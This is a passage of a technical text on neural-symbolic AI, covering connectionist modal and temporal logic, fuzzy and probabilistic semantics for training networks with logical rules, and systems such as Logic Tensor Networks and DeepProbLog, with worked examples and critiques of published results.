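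The networks also treat "possibly" (◇) differently from Kripke's semantics. In Kripke's semantics, if ◇p is true at world 1, then p is true at some accessible world, but not necessarily at world 2. The networks make p true at whichever world the designer picked, where it may trigger further rules. This inference is unsound by Kripke's standard. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues acknowledge that different choices can lead to different fixed points, and suggest running a separate group of networks for each choice. In the example, the network also makes ◇p true at world 3, although it is false there by Kripke's definition because no world is accessible from world 3.

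The connections can also keep a conclusion true after its support is gone. In the example, □q at world 1 makes q true at worlds 2 and 3, and q at those worlds makes □q true at world 1. If all three units start true, they stay true even when r is false. An earlier paper by d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, *A Connectionist Inductive Learning System for Modal Logic Programming*, claims that the networks reach a unique answer from any starting state if the program is "acceptable", which roughly means that no proposition depends on itself. But the paper applies this condition only to the written rules, so it doesn't rule out loops that run through the connections. For programs without negation, starting with every unit false avoids the problem.

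Modal operators resemble first-order quantifiers, since "necessarily" means "at all accessible worlds". The earlier paper therefore presents the method as a contribution to representing quantification in neural networks. With a fixed list of worlds, however, □q at world 1 is only an abbreviation for "q at world 2 and q at world 3". The book points out that a designer can redraw the group as one large network with a separate unit for each proposition at each world. In effect, the method translates a modal program into a propositional one and runs it on CILP. The translation is a legitimate way to implement a modal logic, but it adds less to CILP than the list of logics suggests.

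### Intuitionistic logic

In intuitionistic logic, a statement is true only if there is a constructive proof of it. "A or not A" is not a law, since we may have neither a proof of A nor a proof of its negation. The semantics again uses a Kripke model, but we can think of its worlds as states of information. The states accessible from a given state are that state itself and possible later ones. "If A then B" is true at a state if B is true at every accessible state where A is true, and "not A" is true at a state if A is true at no accessible state.

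To represent an implication, the designer copies the rule into the network of every accessible state. To represent the negation of A, the designer adds a unit that receives A from each of these networks with a weight of −1 and switches on when A is false in all of them. *A Connectionist Model for Constructive Modal Reasoning* (Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, 2005) combines this construction with "necessarily" and "possibly".

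The 2009 book states that every intuitionistic program of this kind has a unique fixed point, but the theorem needs a restriction on loops, like the one for CILP. The book argues that the program contains no negation once each ¬A has a new name, such as A′. However, the unit for A′ still depends on A being false. The single rule A ← ¬A makes A switch back and forth forever, as it does in an ordinary logic program. The rule has an intuitionistic model, in which A is true, but the network never settles on it.

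### The muddy children puzzle

The standard test for this family of systems is the muddy children puzzle, a puzzle about knowledge that inspired the development of epistemic logic, according to *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026). Three children have mud on their faces after playing in a garden. Each child can see the others' faces but not her own. A caretaker announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks them all three times whether they know if they are muddy. They all answer no the first two times and yes the third.

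Possible worlds explain why. Each child is either muddy or clean, so there are eight worlds, and the children's answers rule them out in groups:

| Event | Worlds it rules out | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement | The one with no muddy child | 7 |
| Everyone answers no | The three with one muddy child | 4 |
| Everyone answers no again | The three with two muddy children | 1 |

If there were only one muddy child, she would see two clean faces and answer yes at once. If there were two, each of them would see one muddy face and infer from the first round of answers that she must be the other muddy child. The announcement matters even though every child can already see mud, because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows at least one child is muddy, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

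Connectionist Temporal Logic of Knowledge solves the puzzle with one network for each child at each time. In the rules, K₁ means "child 1 knows that", p₁ means "child 1 is muddy", and q₂ means "at least two children are muddy". Child 1 has four rules that apply in every round:

K₁p₁ ← K₁q₁ ∧ K₁¬p₂ ∧ K₁¬p₃

K₁p₁ ← K₁q₂ ∧ K₁¬p₂

K₁p₁ ← K₁q₂ ∧ K₁¬p₃

K₁p₁ ← K₁q₃

Two more rules connect one round to the next, with ○ meaning "at the next time":

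Time 1: ○K₁q₂ ← ¬K₁p₁ ∧ ¬K₂p₂ ∧ ¬K₃p₃

Time 2: ○K₁q₃ ← ¬K₁p₁ ∧ ¬K₂p₂ ∧ ¬K₃p₃

The other two children have corresponding rules. At time 1, child 1 knows q₁ from the announcement, but she sees two muddy faces, so none of her first four rules applies. The same is true of the other two. Since none of the children knows that she is muddy, the first temporal rule makes K₁q₂ true at time 2. Again none of the four rules applies, and the second temporal rule makes K₁q₃ true at time 3. The last of the four rules then gives K₁p₁, which means that child 1 knows she is muddy.

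The connections for ○ work like those for ◇, except that the designer doesn't have to make an arbitrary choice, because each time point has exactly one successor. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that these networks, too, compute the fixed-point operator of their program. *Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, contains the same solution and a sketch of the proof.

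The networks reach the right answer at the right time, but they don't represent the puzzle's eight possible worlds. Each network represents a child, and K₁p₁ is an ordinary proposition. The people who wrote the rules had already reasoned about the possible worlds and encoded the results in the rules. Common knowledge is also only implicit in how the designers connected the units, as the book acknowledges. The solution therefore shows that networks can apply rules about knowledge over time, but not that they can derive those rules from the semantics of knowledge.

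### What the networks learned

The book reports two experiments in which networks learned part of the puzzle from examples. Each example described what child 1 knew about the other children and the number of muddy faces, and the network had to determine whether she knew that she was muddy. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues trained one set of networks from examples alone and gave another set a single rule before training. This rule was the first of the four above in the modal version, and the one that makes K₁q₂ true at time 2 in the temporal version.

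Both experiments used 32 examples and eightfold cross-validation, which means training each of eight networks on 28 examples and testing it on the remaining four. All the networks learned their training examples almost perfectly. The table gives their accuracy on the test examples and the number of correct answers each percentage implies.

| Version | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
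| Modal | 84.37% (27 of 32) | 93.75% (30 of 32) |
| Temporal | 81.25% (26 of 32) | 87.5% (28 of 32) |

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues conclude that the results support the use of background knowledge. The differences come to only three examples and two examples, however, and the book reports no repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance.

The temporal experiment is also easier than its percentages make it seem. Its examples are the 32 combinations of true and false for five inputs: K₁¬p₂, K₁¬p₃, K₁q₁, K₁q₂ and K₁q₃. By the four rules, child 1 knows that she is muddy in 23 of them, so a network that always answered yes would score about 72%. At most 12 of the combinations could occur in the puzzle. In some of the others, child 1 knows both that all three children are muddy and that child 2 is clean.

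In both experiments, training took place inside the individual networks. The connections that carry the modal and temporal rules stayed fixed, so the networks learned when to activate K₁p₁ but nothing about accessibility or the order of time. In the book, the designers built the full solution by hand, and the trained networks made mistakes on the test examples even with a rule to help them. The 2019 survey by d'Avila Garcez and colleagues nevertheless says that researchers "were able to learn full solutions" to several problems, including this puzzle. The researchers left extracting modal and temporal rules from trained networks to future work, so these experiments don't show whether the rules they supplied survived training.

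### Larger problems

The book's other applications include a card game and the wise men puzzle, which is similar to the muddy children puzzle except that people answer in turn. These are small enough for a designer to list every world, agent and time in advance. The hand-built solution for three children takes nine networks, one for each child in each of three rounds. Following the same pattern with n children, each child needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules per round, one for every set of other children who might be clean. Ten children would need 100 networks with 512 such rules each, or 51,200 hidden units for these rules alone.

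Some later systems don't copy the network for each time point. The 2019 survey describes Sequential Connectionist Temporal Logic, which extends CILP with a recurrent network, and Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Agents, which represent temporal rules in recurrent Boltzmann machines. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a longer period doesn't require more units.

Learning which worlds are accessible is harder in the original design because the hidden units between the networks use step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold and give backpropagation no usable gradient. The designers accepted this because they did not intend to train these units, and step functions made the construction simpler.

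## Learning with degrees of truth

A rule that can only be true or false, like the step functions in the modal networks, provides no useful gradient for training. Suppose a network that labels pictures must satisfy the rule that all ravens are black. For one picture, it outputs 0.6 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black". If everything above 0.5 counts as true, these outputs break the rule. Raising "black" to 0.31 doesn't change that, so the gradient is zero and training changes nothing.

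Fuzzy semantics computes the rule's degree of truth directly from the two outputs, without a threshold. One common formula gives 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. Raising the output for "black" by 0.01 now raises the rule's truth by 0.006, and training can use this slope once the rule is part of the loss.

### Three versions of "and" and "or"

A fuzzy logic computes "a and b" with a function called a t-norm. A t-norm gives the same value regardless of the order or grouping of its inputs, never decreases when an input increases, and returns a when it combines a with 1. All t-norms agree with the classical truth table when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they differ in between. If "not a" is 1 − a, "or" follows from "and", because "a or b" means that a and b are not both false. The table defines the three best-known versions and applies them to a statement p that is true to degree 0.5.

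| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b) | ab | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
| a or b | max(a, b) | a + b − ab | min(a + b, 1) |
| p and not p | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| p or not p | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| p and p | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In classical logic, "p and not p" is always false, "p or not p" is always true, and "p and p" has the same value as p. The Gödel version keeps only the last of these laws, the Łukasiewicz version keeps only the first two, and the product version keeps none.

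Some of these failures depend on the negation. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) uses the negation that logicians traditionally pair with Gödel and product logic. Under it, "not p" is 1 if p is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. This makes "p and not p" false in all three logics, but it brings back the jump that fuzzy semantics was supposed to remove. Systems that learn by gradient descent therefore tend to use 1 − p for "not p", so theorems about Gödel and product logic do not automatically apply to them.

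Degrees of truth also differ from probabilities. All three logics are truth-functional, so they give "p or p" the same value as "p or q" whenever p and q have equal degrees. For degrees of 0.5, the Łukasiewicz value is 1. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives the example of a rule that someone is happy only if they have a coffee or a publication. If the person is completely happy, and "coffee" and "publication" are each true to degree 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic counts the rule as fully satisfied. A probabilistic semantics avoids this by adding up the probabilities of the cases in which the formula is true.

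### How the gradients differ

The choice of logic also determines which of a network's outputs training changes. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the example of a picture with two objects and the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network gives 0.9 to "the first object is a chair" and 0.95 to "the second object is part of the first". For the second object, it gives only 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest".

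They work out the product version. The table below compares all three logics for this pair of objects, where "if A then C" means "not A, or C". The first row gives the rule's degree of truth, and the other rows give its rate of change as each output rises.

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the rule | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Second object is a cushion | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
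| Second object is an armrest | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| First object is a chair | 0 | −0.43 | −1 |
| Second object is part of the first | 0 | −0.41 | −1 |

The Gödel version changes only "cushion". The product version changes all four outputs, "cushion" most of all, which is sensible because "cushion" already scores higher than the other option. The Łukasiewicz version changes all four by the same amount. Once "cushion" reaches 0.75, the rule's truth is 1 and every slope drops to zero, even though the network's classification of the object is still uncertain.

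These differences grow when a rule covers many examples. With the minimum, only the worst example produces a correction, and that example may be a genuine exception, such as a raven painted red. The minimum can also make training go back and forth. In "(a or b) and (not a or c)" with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the gradient raises a until it passes 0.5 and then lowers it. Van Krieken and colleagues started from random values and reached a fully true result in only 88.8% of attempts.

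The Łukasiewicz conjunction of n statements has a non-zero gradient only if their average degree of truth exceeds (n − 1)/n. If the degrees are random, the probability of this is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two statements, 1/120 for five and less than one in three million for ten.

The product has a different weakness, which is that its gradient can be tiny even when the conjunction is almost completely false. The slope of ab with respect to a is b, so if both degrees are 0.01, each slope is only 0.01. Taking the logarithm helps because it turns the product into a sum in which each degree a has the slope 1/a, so the most badly violated examples get the largest corrections. This is closely related to the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use.

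When a network's output violates a rule of the form "if A then C", training can raise C or lower A. For example, if the network reports a raven that isn't black, training can raise "black" or lower "raven". Van Krieken and colleagues argue that lowering "raven" is usually the right correction, because most things that aren't black are not ravens. The product version of the rule, 1 − a + ac, where a and c are the degrees of truth of A and C, raises C in proportion to a and lowers A in proportion to 1 − c. The traditional Gödel implication has the value 1 if a ≤ c and otherwise c, so it can only raise C.

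### Tests on handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these predictions on the MNIST digits. They gave a network labels for 1% of the images and used rules to train it on the rest. One set of rules was about pairs of images that show the same digit. For example, if two images show the same digit and one is a zero, the other is also a zero. Another set was about pairs of images whose digits add up to 9. A network trained on the labels alone recognised 95.2% of the test digits.

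The table gives the percentage accuracy with rules. In the first two columns, all the operators come from one logic. In the last two, only the operator named in the heading changes, and the other operators are a fixed mixture.

| | Same digit | Sum of 9 | "For all" (same digit) | "And" and "or" (sum of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.3 | 95.2 | 86.6 | 20.4 |
| Product | 96.5 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 20.3 |
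| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 95.2 | 78.2 | 97.0 |

The product logic is the only one of the three that, when used throughout, clearly improves on training with the labels alone. That comparison isn't quite fair, since van Krieken and colleagues gave the rules ten times as much weight in the loss for the product logic as for the others. But every run in the "for all" column used the same weight, and there the product, in its logarithmic form, does best by a wide margin. On the sum-of-9 problem, the gradient of the full Łukasiewicz logic was zero for the entire run.

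The ranking reverses in the last column, so no version is best in every role. A single "and" or "or" has far fewer inputs than a "for all" over many images, which makes the Łukasiewicz gradient less likely to vanish.

The results for "if" support the argument about ravens. The Gödel implication reached only 90.5%, while the Łukasiewicz implication, which has the same slope for C but can also lower A, reached 96.0%. With the Goguen implication, another traditional choice, 99% of the gradient went into raising conclusions, almost all of which were false.

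The best result, 98.0%, came from using both sets of rules and mixing operators from different logics. As van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge, the mixture no longer obeys the usual logical laws. It also did worse than Ladder Networks, a method without logical rules, for which they cite 99.2% with 1,000 labelled images. The results come from one simple data set, and the better operators often differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), which repeats these findings, still calls for a proper empirical comparison of methods that use logic as background knowledge.

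### Logic Tensor Networks

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) applied degrees of truth to first-order logic. A later paper with the same title (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) described the system in full. More recent work, such as *sLTN* (2026), cites uses of the system in medical imaging, music recommendation and procurement.

The system's language, Real Logic, has the syntax of first-order logic, but every symbol stands for something numerical. A name such as "Alice" stands for a tensor, an array of numbers that might hold Alice's age and height or the pixels of her photograph. A predicate such as "smokes" stands for a function, often a neural network, that converts a tensor into a degree of truth. A variable stands for a finite list of examples. One network for "smokes" can therefore compute a degree of truth for any number of people, including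 new ones. A single formula can also express that friends of smokers tend to smoke, whereas CILP++ had to break such a rule down into propositions first.

Badreddine and colleagues use the product versions of "and", "or" and "if", and they treat quantifiers as a kind of average. For n examples with degrees a₁ to aₙ:

For all: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

For some: ((1/n) Σ aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The designer chooses the number p, which must be at least 1. If three ravens are black to degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, "all ravens are black" is true to degree 0.60 with p = 1, 0.46 with p = 2 and 0.19 with p = 10. As p grows, the value approaches the minimum, 0.1. A low p makes the rule tolerant of exceptions, and Badreddine and colleagues say that "for all" then means something closer to "for some".

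These averages differ from classical logic even when every example is completely true or completely false. With p = 2 and 100 ravens, one of them white, "all ravens are black" is true to degree 0.9, and "some raven is white" is true only to degree 0.1. In classical logic, the first statement is false and the second is true.

Training adjusts the networks' weights to raise the combined truth of all the formulas, which Badreddine and colleagues call satisfaction. The loss is 1 minus the satisfaction. Labelled examples are also written as formulas. To train a classifier A, the designer states that A is true of all positive examples and false of all negative ones. A classifier can be accurate without high satisfaction. If it outputs 0.6 for every positive example and 0.4 for every negative one, it makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but its satisfaction is only 0.6.

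The product operators still have zero or unlimited slopes at some extreme values, so Badreddine and colleagues move the inputs slightly away from 0 or 1. This makes training more stable, but the resulting "and" is not a t-norm, because combining a false statement with a true one gives a small positive number instead of 0.

For given weights and data, Real Logic assigns every formula a definite value, which the system computes. Determining what follows from a theory is harder because there are infinitely many possible weights. Badreddine and colleagues choose a threshold q between 0.5 and 1 and say that a formula follows from a theory if it is true to at least degree q for all weights that satisfy the theory to at least degree q.

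Under this definition, a formula can fail to follow from a theory that contains it. For example, a theory might have two formulas, A and B, with q set to 0.9. If A is true to degree 0.88 and B to degree 1, the average with p = 2 is about 0.92, so the theory counts as satisfied but A does not. Requiring each formula to reach 0.9 separately would solve this problem, but one of the most basic inferences in logic would still fail. If A and "if A then B" are both true to degree 0.9, B is true only to degree 0.89.

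To test whether a formula follows from a theory, Badreddine and colleagues search for weights that satisfy the theory but leave the formula's truth value below the threshold q. Such a counterexample shows that the formula doesn't follow, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it does, because gradient descent can miss counterexamples. They report that the search is still better than training the system once and checking the formula's value, which may reflect only one of many ways to satisfy the theory.

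### Logical Neural Networks

In *Logical Neural Networks* (2020), Riegel, Gray and colleagues instead put the logic into the units themselves. Each unit represents a proposition or a connective and holds a lower and an upper bound on its degree of truth. With a threshold α, a statement is true if both bounds are at least α and false if both are at most 1 − α. A unit normally starts as "unknown", with a low lower bound and a high upper bound. The two bounds distinguish a statement about which nothing is known from one that is half true, which a single degree of 0.5 can't do. A lower bound that exceeds the upper one indicates a contradiction.

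Suppose the rule D ← E is true to at least degree 0.95 in Łukasiewicz logic. If E is at least 0.9, D must be at least 0.85. Unlike in a CILP network, the rule also works backwards, so if D is at most 0.1, E must be at most 0.15. New information can only tighten the bounds, so this reasoning doesn't withdraw a conclusion the way a CILP network does when B loses its support.

Weights let some conditions count more than others. A weighted Łukasiewicz "and" has the value β − Σ wᵢ(1 − aᵢ), limited to the range 0 to 1. If β and all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary version. If one weight falls to 0.2, however, the result can be 0.8 even when that condition is completely false, so the unit no longer represents "and".

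The weights must therefore meet two requirements. If all n conditions are at least α, the result must be at least α, and if any condition is at most 1 − α, the result must be at most 1 − α. For two conditions and α = 0.8, weights of 1.5 and β = 1.4 just meet both. In general, equal weights can meet both requirements only if α is greater than n/(n + 1). This is CILP's condition on Amin, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

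The main theoretical result comes from *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020), which describes an inference algorithm for formulas with intermediate truth-values. According to the paper, the algorithm is sound and complete for Logical Neural Networks, the first such result for a neural-symbolic system. CILP's earlier correctness theorem covered only true and false. The result for Logical Neural Networks covers what follows from given formulas and weights, so it doesn't show that training will find weights that represent the intended rules.

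### Laws that cannot hold together

Each fuzzy logic in the table of "and" and "or" gives up at least one classical law. In 1993 the computer scientist Charles Elkan argued that the Gödel version cannot avoid this. Classical logic treats "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B" as equivalent. If A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4, the Gödel values of these formulas are 0.8 and 0.6. If classically equivalent formulas must always have equal values, any two statements must be equally far from 0.5. A plainly false statement has the value 0, so every other statement must have the value 0 or 1.

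The other two logics collapse to the values 0 and 1 even more easily. If "p and p" must equal p, the product logic requires p² = p, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and the Łukasiewicz logic gives the same result. The minimum is the only t-norm that satisfies this law for every truth value.

Defenders of fuzzy logic replied that they had never accepted all the classical equivalences. They see no reason why "tall or not tall" should be completely true of someone who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. This resolves the charge of inconsistency, but the failed equivalences still matter for learning, because two classically equivalent ways of writing a rule can produce different losses and gradients. Van Krieken and colleagues say that using one logic throughout has the advantage of giving classically equivalent formulas equal values, but this holds only for some equivalences, since "p and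 p" can still have a different value from p in their product logic.

Varnai and Dimarogonas found another conflict while studying how to turn specifications into rewards for learning systems. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), they work with signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how quantities such as a robot's position should change over time. Positive values mean true, and negative values mean false. They showed that a conjunction can't have all three of these properties:

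- idempotence: "p and p" has the same value as p;
- associativity: the grouping of the parts makes no difference;
- shadow-lifting: improving any one part improves the whole.

We can see why by comparing the values (1, 1, 1 + ε) with (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. Associativity lets us group the equal values and idempotence lets us merge them, so both conjunctions reduce to (1, 1 + ε) and have the same value. But the second conjunction is the same as the first except for one higher part, so shadow-lifting requires it to have a higher value.

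Each of the conjunctions in this section gives up at least one of these properties:

| Conjunction | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product, for degrees above 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | No |
| The "for all" average in Logic Tensor Networks | Yes | No | Yes |

A measure with shadow-lifting can still be hard to learn from. Varnai and Dimarogonas examine an existing measure with this property and find that rewarding every small improvement too strongly can leave a learner stuck in a local optimum on more complex tasks.

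### Comparing differentiable logics

Some logics for training use values other than degrees between 0 and 1. In DL2, a formula's value is a penalty, which is 0 when the formula is true. The penalty for "a ≤ b" is the amount by which a exceeds b, or 0 if it doesn't. "And" adds penalties, and "or" multiplies them. These penalties suit numerical requirements, such as a limit on how much a network's output may change when its input changes slightly. But DL2 has no general "not", so the user has to rewrite a negated requirement as a different comparison.

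*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) introduces one language that can express formulas for DL2, STL and several fuzzy logics, and separates the language from the choice of semantics. A user can then state a requirement once, train with different logics, and compare them under the same conditions.

Affeldt and colleagues doubt that experiments alone can settle which logic to use. They defined DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and found errors and missing steps in published proofs. They also gave DL2 a set of inference rules and proved them sound, which no one had done before. This proof covers deductions from one formula to another. It does not show that a trained network satisfies the formula in its loss, which needs a separate check.

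Affeldt and colleagues' results for STL show the conflict between logic and learning again. STL's conjunction has a parameter ν, and the version intended for learning, with a finite ν, has shadow-lifting. They argue that this version is unlikely to have a standard proof system. As ν grows without limit, the conjunction becomes the minimum. They gave that version sound inference rules, but it lacks shadow-lifting, since improving one part of a conjunction doesn't always improve the whole.

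## Learning with probabilities of truth

A probabilistic semantics also gives formulas numbers between 0 and 1, but in any particular situation each formula is either true or false. A formula's number is the total probability of the situations in which it is true.

*From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. The example has four uncertain facts: a burglary happens (probability 0.1), an earthquake happens (0.05), Mary hears the alarm (0.3), and John hears it (0.6). The rules are certain: a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it.

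A possible world is here one complete choice of true or false for the facts, so four facts give 16 worlds. If the facts are independent, the probability of a world is a product. The world in which nothing happens and nobody hears anything has the probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.2394. The probability of a formula is the total for the worlds in which it is true:

P(φ) = Σ p(ω), summed over all worlds ω in which φ is true

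"Burglary and earthquake" is true in four worlds, whose probabilities add up to 0.005. The same kind of sum gives "Mary calls" a probability of 0.0435. Adding up the probabilities of the worlds where a formula is true is called weighted model counting, because those worlds are the formula's models and their probabilities are the weights.

### What each semantics gives up

Probability keeps every law of classical logic. Classically equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds, so they have the same probability, and a formula true in every world has probability 1. The designer can therefore write a rule in any equivalent form without affecting training, whereas with fuzzy semantics the choice of form can affect it.

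The price is that probability is not truth-functional. If A and B each have the probability 0.5, we can't work out the probability of "A and B" without knowing how the two are related:

| Relation between A and B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| B is true exactly when A is false | 0 | 1 |
| A and B are independent | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B is true exactly when A is true | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three rows match the Łukasiewicz, product and Gödel values for two statements of degree 0.5. More generally, if statements A and B have probabilities a and b, the Łukasiewicz "and" is the lowest probability that "A and B" can have, the Gödel "and" is the highest, and the product is the probability if A and B are independent. Using one of these logics therefore means assuming the same relation between every pair of statements, even when it doesn't hold.

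*ULLER* (van Krieken, Badreddine and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common language for neural-symbolic systems and gives an example with dice. The probability that one throw is both a six and even is 1/6, but the probability that one throw is a six and a second throw is even is 1/12. The parts have probabilities 1/6 and 1/2 in both cases, so these alone don't determine the combined probability. The language therefore requires users to specify whether two statements refer to the same throw.

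No semantics with intermediate truth values can be both truth-functional and in full agreement with classical logic. Suppose that A and "not A" both have the value 0.5. Classical logic requires "A and A" to have the value 0.5 and "A and not A" to have the value 0. A truth-functional "and" would have to return these two different results from the same inputs, 0.5 and 0.5. A designer therefore has to choose between a semantics that needs only one quick pass through the formula and one that agrees with classical logic but has to keep track of how the parts are related.

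### DeepProbLog

DeepProbLog, the system from the digit-addition example, extends the probabilistic logic programming language ProbLog. A ProbLog programmer writes a probability next to a fact, as in the alarm example, and in DeepProbLog a neural network can supply that probability. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) shows a version of the alarm example in which one network estimates the probability of a burglary from a video and another that of an earthquake from a seismic sensor.

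To answer a query, the system finds the ways the rules can prove it, combines them into a formula about the uncertain facts, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit takes the networks' outputs as inputs and computes the probability of the query. Every operation in the circuit is differentiable, so backpropagation can continue through the circuit into the networks.

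Suppose two images of digits are labeled with their sum, 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being 0 and 0.3 of being 1, and the second image 0.4 of being 0 and 0.6 of being 1. The digits add up to 1 if they are 0 and 1, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or 1 and 0, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The label therefore has a total probability of 0.54, and the loss is −ln 0.54, or about 0.62. The loss would be 0 if the network gave either of these readings a probability of 1.

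The table shows how fast the probability of the sum rises with each output. This rate equals the probability that the other image shows the digit needed to complete the sum.

| Output | Current value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| First image is 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| First image is 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second image is 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second image is 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

All four slopes are positive, but the probabilities can't all rise, because the network's last layer converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 for each image. Given that the two digits sum to 1, the first image is a 0 with probability 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. Training raises the raw score for "0" in proportion to the difference between this probability and the current 0.70, which is 0.08. Likewise, it raises the second image's score for "1" in proportion to 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. The second correction is larger because the current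 probability is lower.

These corrections depend on the network's own current estimates. If the network had initially given "1 and 0" a higher probability, the same label would have raised that probability further. The network needs other examples to correct such a mistake, such as pairs with the sum 0, which can only be two zeros.

### Semantic loss

Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same calculation to train networks with a propositional rule and no logic program. It treats each of the network's outputs as the probability of an independent proposition. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule.

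Marra and colleagues give the example of a rule that an image belongs to exactly one of three classes. If a network gives the classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability that only the first is true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. For the second and third, it is 0.054 and 0.014. The probability that the rule holds is the sum of these, 0.572, and the loss is its negative natural logarithm, about 0.56. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right class, so a designer can apply the loss to unlabelled images and add it to the ordinary loss for labelled ones.

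After training with semantic loss, as with other penalties, the network runs without the rule, and Derkinderen and colleagues note that this requires less computation. In DeepProbLog, the program still computes every answer after training, so the alarm is always consistent with the rule for burglaries and earthquakes.

### The cost of exact counting

With n propositions there are 2ⁿ worlds, and adding up their probabilities one by one soon becomes impossible. Two rows of 15 digits, for example, have 10³⁰ possible readings. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy an arbitrary propositional formula, and no known method is fast in every case.

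Compilation rewrites a formula so that simple arithmetic gives the right probability. Adding the probabilities of a burglary (0.1) and an earthquake (0.05) gives 0.15, which is too high because it counts the worlds with both twice. If we rewrite "burglary or earthquake" as "burglary, or earthquake without burglary", the two alternatives can't be true together, so adding their probabilities correctly gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. If the facts are independent, multiplication is correct for an "and" whose two parts share no facts. A compiler turns the whole formula into a circuit with these properties. This may take a long time, but the system can then reuse the circuit for every new example with the same formula. For some formulas, the circuit is too large to build.

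The other option is to approximate, either by keeping only the most probable proofs or by sampling. A system that samples draws random readings from the network, runs the rules on each, and strengthens the readings that give the right answer. Sampling fails if almost no reading gives the right answer, because the system then has almost nothing to strengthen. For long additions, it helps to score each digit of the sum separately, because even an untrained network will often get one digit right by chance.

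Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, list the percentage of sums that several systems get right for numbers of 4 and 15 digits:

| System | Counting | 4 digits | 15 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSoftLog | Exact | 93.5 | 77.1 |
| PLIA | Exact | 91.8 | 79.0 |
| A-NeSI | Approximate | 92.6 | 76.8 |
| EXAL | Approximate | 91.7 | 73.3 |
| Scallop | Approximate | 90.9 | Out of time |

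Scores can fall for longer numbers even if the systems recognise digits equally well, because each sum depends on more images. A sum of two 15-digit numbers depends on 30 images, so a network that reads 99.1% of digits correctly gets only about 76% of the sums right. On this task, a good approximation does almost as well as exact counting. But addition is unusually easy to break into small steps, so this result may not hold for other rules.

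### The independence assumption

The digit example multiplied 0.7 by 0.6, which is correct only if the two digits are independent given the images. Most probabilistic systems make this assumption about all the symbols that their networks recognise. Under this assumption, learning the value of one symbol would not change the network's probabilities for the others, given the same input. The symbols may still be related in the world.

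Assuming that two digits are independent reduces the number of free parameters in their joint distribution from 99 to 18. *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) describes the saving as a reduction from exponential to linear growth, but calls the assumption "often too restrictive".

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) examines what a network can't represent when it treats the probabilities of different facts as independent. Its example is a traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. If the network gives the lights independent probabilities r and g of being on, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg. This equals 1 only if r or g is 0, so the network can satisfy the rule completely only by treating one particular light as certainly off. It can't represent exactly one light being on with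 either equally likely, because setting r and g to 0.5 would give the forbidden case a probability of 0.25.

Their first theorem generalises this. An independent distribution satisfies a rule with certainty only if the propositions it is certain about guarantee the rule by themselves. This is because, if the network is uncertain about several propositions and treats them as independent, every combination of their values has a nonzero probability, so the rule must hold for every combination.

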